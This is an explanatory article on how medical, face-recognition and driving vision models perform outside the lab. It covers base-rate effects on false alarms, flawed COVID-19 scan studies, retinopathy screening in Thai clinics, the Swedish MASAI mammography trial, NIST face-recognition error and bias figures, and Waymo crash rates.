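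Now suppose a clinic uses the same detector on 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill. It flags 90 of the 100 ill people, but also 990 of the 9,900 well ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = s × p / (s × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, q is the specificity and p is the share of people who are ill. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would only lift the 8% to 9%, but raising the specificity to 99% would lift it to 48%. Accuracy is a poor guide here. A program that never raised an alarm would be right about 99% of these people, compared with 90% for the detector.

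Ordinary accuracy counts false alarms and misses equally, but whether 8% is good enough depends on the consequences of the errors. The clinic gets 11 false alarms for every ill person it finds, which may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a second look at a scan, but not if it leads straight to surgery. Patrick Grother, who tests face recognition at NIST, the US standards agency, similarly points out that an owner whose phone fails to recognise them can usually try again, while a false match in a database search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

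Real images can also be of lower quality than the test images, a form of the distribution shift that already lowers scores in laboratory tests. Using a model in practice also requires someone to take the picture, wait for the answer and act on it.

### COVID-19 scans

In 2020, researchers rushed to build models that could detect COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. A team of clinicians and AI developers searched for every paper and preprint on the subject from 1 January to 3 October that year. The search returned 2,212 results, of which 320 were relevant after a full reading. The team dropped 258 of these for poor documentation or low quality, and none of the remaining 62 described a model of potential clinical use.

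The better X-ray models had published accuracies of 88% to 99%. But the reviewers found a high risk of bias in 55 of the 62 papers and could not rule it out in the other seven. In 48 papers, researchers had tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. In another paper, the outside test data turned out to include the model's training data.

Sixteen papers took their pneumonia images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, and most didn't mention the ages. The COVID-19 patients were generally adults. On a hypothetical test set of 500 X-rays of adults with COVID-19 and 500 of children with pneumonia, a model that had only learned to recognise a small ribcage would get all 1,000 right, but on an adult ward it would diagnose COVID-19 in every patient.

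Public image collections also caused problems. Many let anyone upload a scan and label it COVID-19. The same scan could also appear in several collections, so researchers who combined them risked testing a model on images it had been trained on.

The reviewers judged papers rather than running the models, so some badly documented models may have worked. The review also covers only the first months of an emergency. Still, a hospital can't responsibly use a model if nobody can tell how its developers chose or tested it. The developers of 132 of the rejected deep-learning models had not explained how they picked the final version. Research effort and reported scores were both high, but there was no sign that patients benefited.

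### An accurate model in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retina specialists when Google tried a screening model there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses normally photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The model was more than 90% accurate and could in principle produce a result in under ten minutes.

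*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses at 11 clinics used a deep learning model for eye screening. The researchers observed screenings and interviewed the nurses over eight months. The model's developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones rather than give an unreliable result. Nurses often photographed dozens of patients an hour in bad light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images.

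At first, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease, and some spent time retaking or editing the images. The system also had to upload each image for processing. One nurse said slow internet had limited her clinic to ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

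A rejected image has much the same effect as a false alarm. Suppose 5% of patients need treatment, and a model rejects the images of 20 patients in every 100 but makes no mistakes on the other 80. This model would get a perfect score on a test that used only clear images. The clinic would still refer 24 people, made up of the 20 whose images were rejected and about four whom the model correctly identified as ill. About five of the 24 would need treatment.

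The researchers reduced the problem without changing the model by having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' records before deciding on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). When the model worked, it also helped nurses identify a problem immediately and refer the patient sooner.

Google's system was also accurate in real use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine clinics in Thailand's national programme. It was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every image as a precaution, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. So most of the trouble came from the lighting, the internet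 connection and the rule for rejected images rather than from the vision model. The study compared diagnoses with those of a panel of specialists, so it can't show whether fewer patients lost their sight.

### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could do part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

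In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists turned on the marks only after reading the images themselves. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false.

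*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added data on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

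| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so false alarms barely increased. Cancer was about as rare as illness in the clinic example, but specificity was so high that nearly a third of recalls were correct, compared with a twelfth there.

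The 44% saving in readings came mostly from the rule for how many radiologists read each examination. If one radiologist reads 90% of examinations and two read the rest, each examination needs an average of 1.1 readings instead of 2, which saves 45%. Assigning the second reader at random would have saved as much. The model's contribution was to select examinations for a second reader and mark suspicious areas well enough that radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings.

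The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This met the limit the researchers had set in advance, which allowed an increase of up to 20%. But the trial doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count in this trial, but the statistics don't support it as a general claim.

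The rise in sensitivity also has to be interpreted carefully. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening, so it can rise without any fall in interval cancers. It would have risen to 78% even if both groups had had 93 interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have been found within two years without AI support. Finding them early could save lives, or it could lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis).

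The types of cancer found suggest that much of the early detection was useful. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The number of lowest-grade cancers confined to where they started, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

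MASAI compared two whole screening procedures, so it can't separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks or the recall instruction. It used one AI program, mammography machines from one manufacturer, and 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience. It also covered only one round of screening and did not record ethnicity, according to AJMC, a health-care journal. The result has some support from other studies. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* mentions non-randomized studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening.

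### Face recognition

Better vision models account for most of the improvement in face recognition. NIST tests every program on the same photographs, which the developers never see, so a better camera or a more careful operator can't explain a better score. The best programs failed to find the right person in about 4% of database searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. In 2024, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), a program from the Japanese company NEC failed in 0.15%, at a setting that raised a false alarm in one of every 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the database. The 2018 and 2024 tests used different rules and photographs, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

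In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes adding his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and using ten programs to search it with other photographs of himself. The programs returned the portrait as the top match even for a 2014 photograph that showed him in full profile.

The remaining errors come mainly from very poor photographs, injuries, children and long gaps between pictures. One 2024 program missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the database held a picture from their early teens and the search photograph was taken ten years later. Twins are also still a problem.

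Even a very low error rate can produce a lot of false alarms in a large database. Suppose a program wrongly matches two different people with probability f. If it compares a stranger's face separately with N people on a list, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If a face recognition system wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people, a visitor who isn't on a 10,000-person watchlist has about a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm. A shop with 2,000 visitors a day would get about 20 false alarms a day. If only one visitor a day was really on the list, at least 19 in 20 alarms would be wrong. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some search programs don't compare a face with each list entry separately, so this calculation doesn't apply to them.

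False alarms are also more common for some groups than for others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a program that raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for eastern European women. For another program, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women. Part of the difference comes from the test database, which has 3.4 times as many East Asian women as eastern European women, so there are more chances of a false match. If false alarms rise in proportion to those numbers, the database accounts for a factor of 3.4 and the program itself for the remaining factor of about 60.

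Misses depend strongly on picture quality, such as when dark skin is poorly exposed. But false matches vary between groups even with excellent pictures, so better photographs would not remove this difference. NIST says one possible cause is that the training images include too few people from some groups. Buyers who look only at overall accuracy could therefore choose a program that works much worse for some of their customers.

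Some of these errors have caused harm. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and regulators said the system produced thousands of false matches. They banned the company from using the technology for five years and noted that false-match rates were higher in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 after face recognition picked out the wrong person. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches the police ran and how many mistakes never came to light.

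Police searches often return a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the match. If the culprit isn't in the database, every face on the list is wrong, and the police depend entirely on the person who reviews it. Grother stresses that people are bad at comparing photographs of strangers, and recent programs are better at it. The reviewer's job is especially hard because the program has picked the closest lookalikes out of perhaps millions of people. A more accurate program would find the culprit more often when he is in the database, but when he isn't, its list would be just as misleading.

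### Driverless cars

Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in a 2025 paper in Traffic Injury Prevention. The study covered 56.7 million miles that the cars had driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January of that year. It took the cars' crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal government, and used human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same places.

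Compared with human drivers, the cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, caused a serious injury or set off an airbag. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common among the cars.

These are large differences in an outcome that people care about directly, which most medical trials of vision models don't show. The researchers worked for the company, although the crash reports are public. The mileage was also too low to conclude much about deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death over this distance.

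This comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from better vision models. Waymo's cars have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as cameras. They use detailed maps and drive only in areas the company has chosen, and staff can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. Replacing human drivers also removes the risk of someone drinking, texting or falling asleep at the wheel. Measuring the contribution of vision would require running the same cars with an older vision model or with some of the sensors turned off. A whole system can be safer than its vision model, as with the cars whose memory for traffic signs may have protected them from sticker attacks. The Waymo result therefore can't be applied to a car that relies on cameras alone, even if that car's software scores higher on image benchmarks.

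### What the successes share

In the cases that went well, the images resembled the ones the developers had prepared for. All the mammograms in MASAI came from one type of machine, and the developers had set up the risk scores in advance so that each score would go to about a tenth of women. Face recognition does best when the person faces the camera in good light, which airports can arrange at their gates but operators of street cameras can't. Changing how pictures are taken can produce this match without a better model. Brighter rooms would have helped the Thai clinics as much as a model that could cope with dim pictures, and probably for less money.

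Someone also tested the system with real patients or passengers before relying on it widely. After the first 80,000 women, the MASAI researchers checked that detection had not fallen, and the Thai researchers found the problem with rejected images while specialists were still checking every patient. Tests on stored images would not have revealed a slow connection or a nurse's habit of retaking photographs. The COVID-19 developers mostly tested their systems only on stored images.

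Some of the outcomes that researchers measured are much closer to actual harm than others. A crash is itself a harm, while finding an extra cancer is only a step towards preventing harm. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software that points out growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Much of the gain was in growths of 5 mm or less, and the trial didn't follow patients to see whether fewer got cancer.

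Handing difficult cases to a person helps only if that person is likely to do better than the program. Swedish radiologists were experts who read each image before turning on the program's marks. A detective comparing two strangers' faces has no such skill, and may already believe the program. Skills can also fade. In a before-and-after study that Sánchez cites, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they got used to AI support, and in 22.4% afterwards. This is a single study, and other things may have changed too, but if the effect is real, a hospital could lose its human backup by using the software every day. Not every system needs a specialist on hand, though. Another eye-disease program had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, with no specialist checking its results on the spot.

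These few cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. A successful trial also applies only to the version researchers tested, and developers keep releasing new ones. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the Transpara version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version. The upgrade would help by sending more cancers to a second reader, but it was no better at identifying interval cancers.
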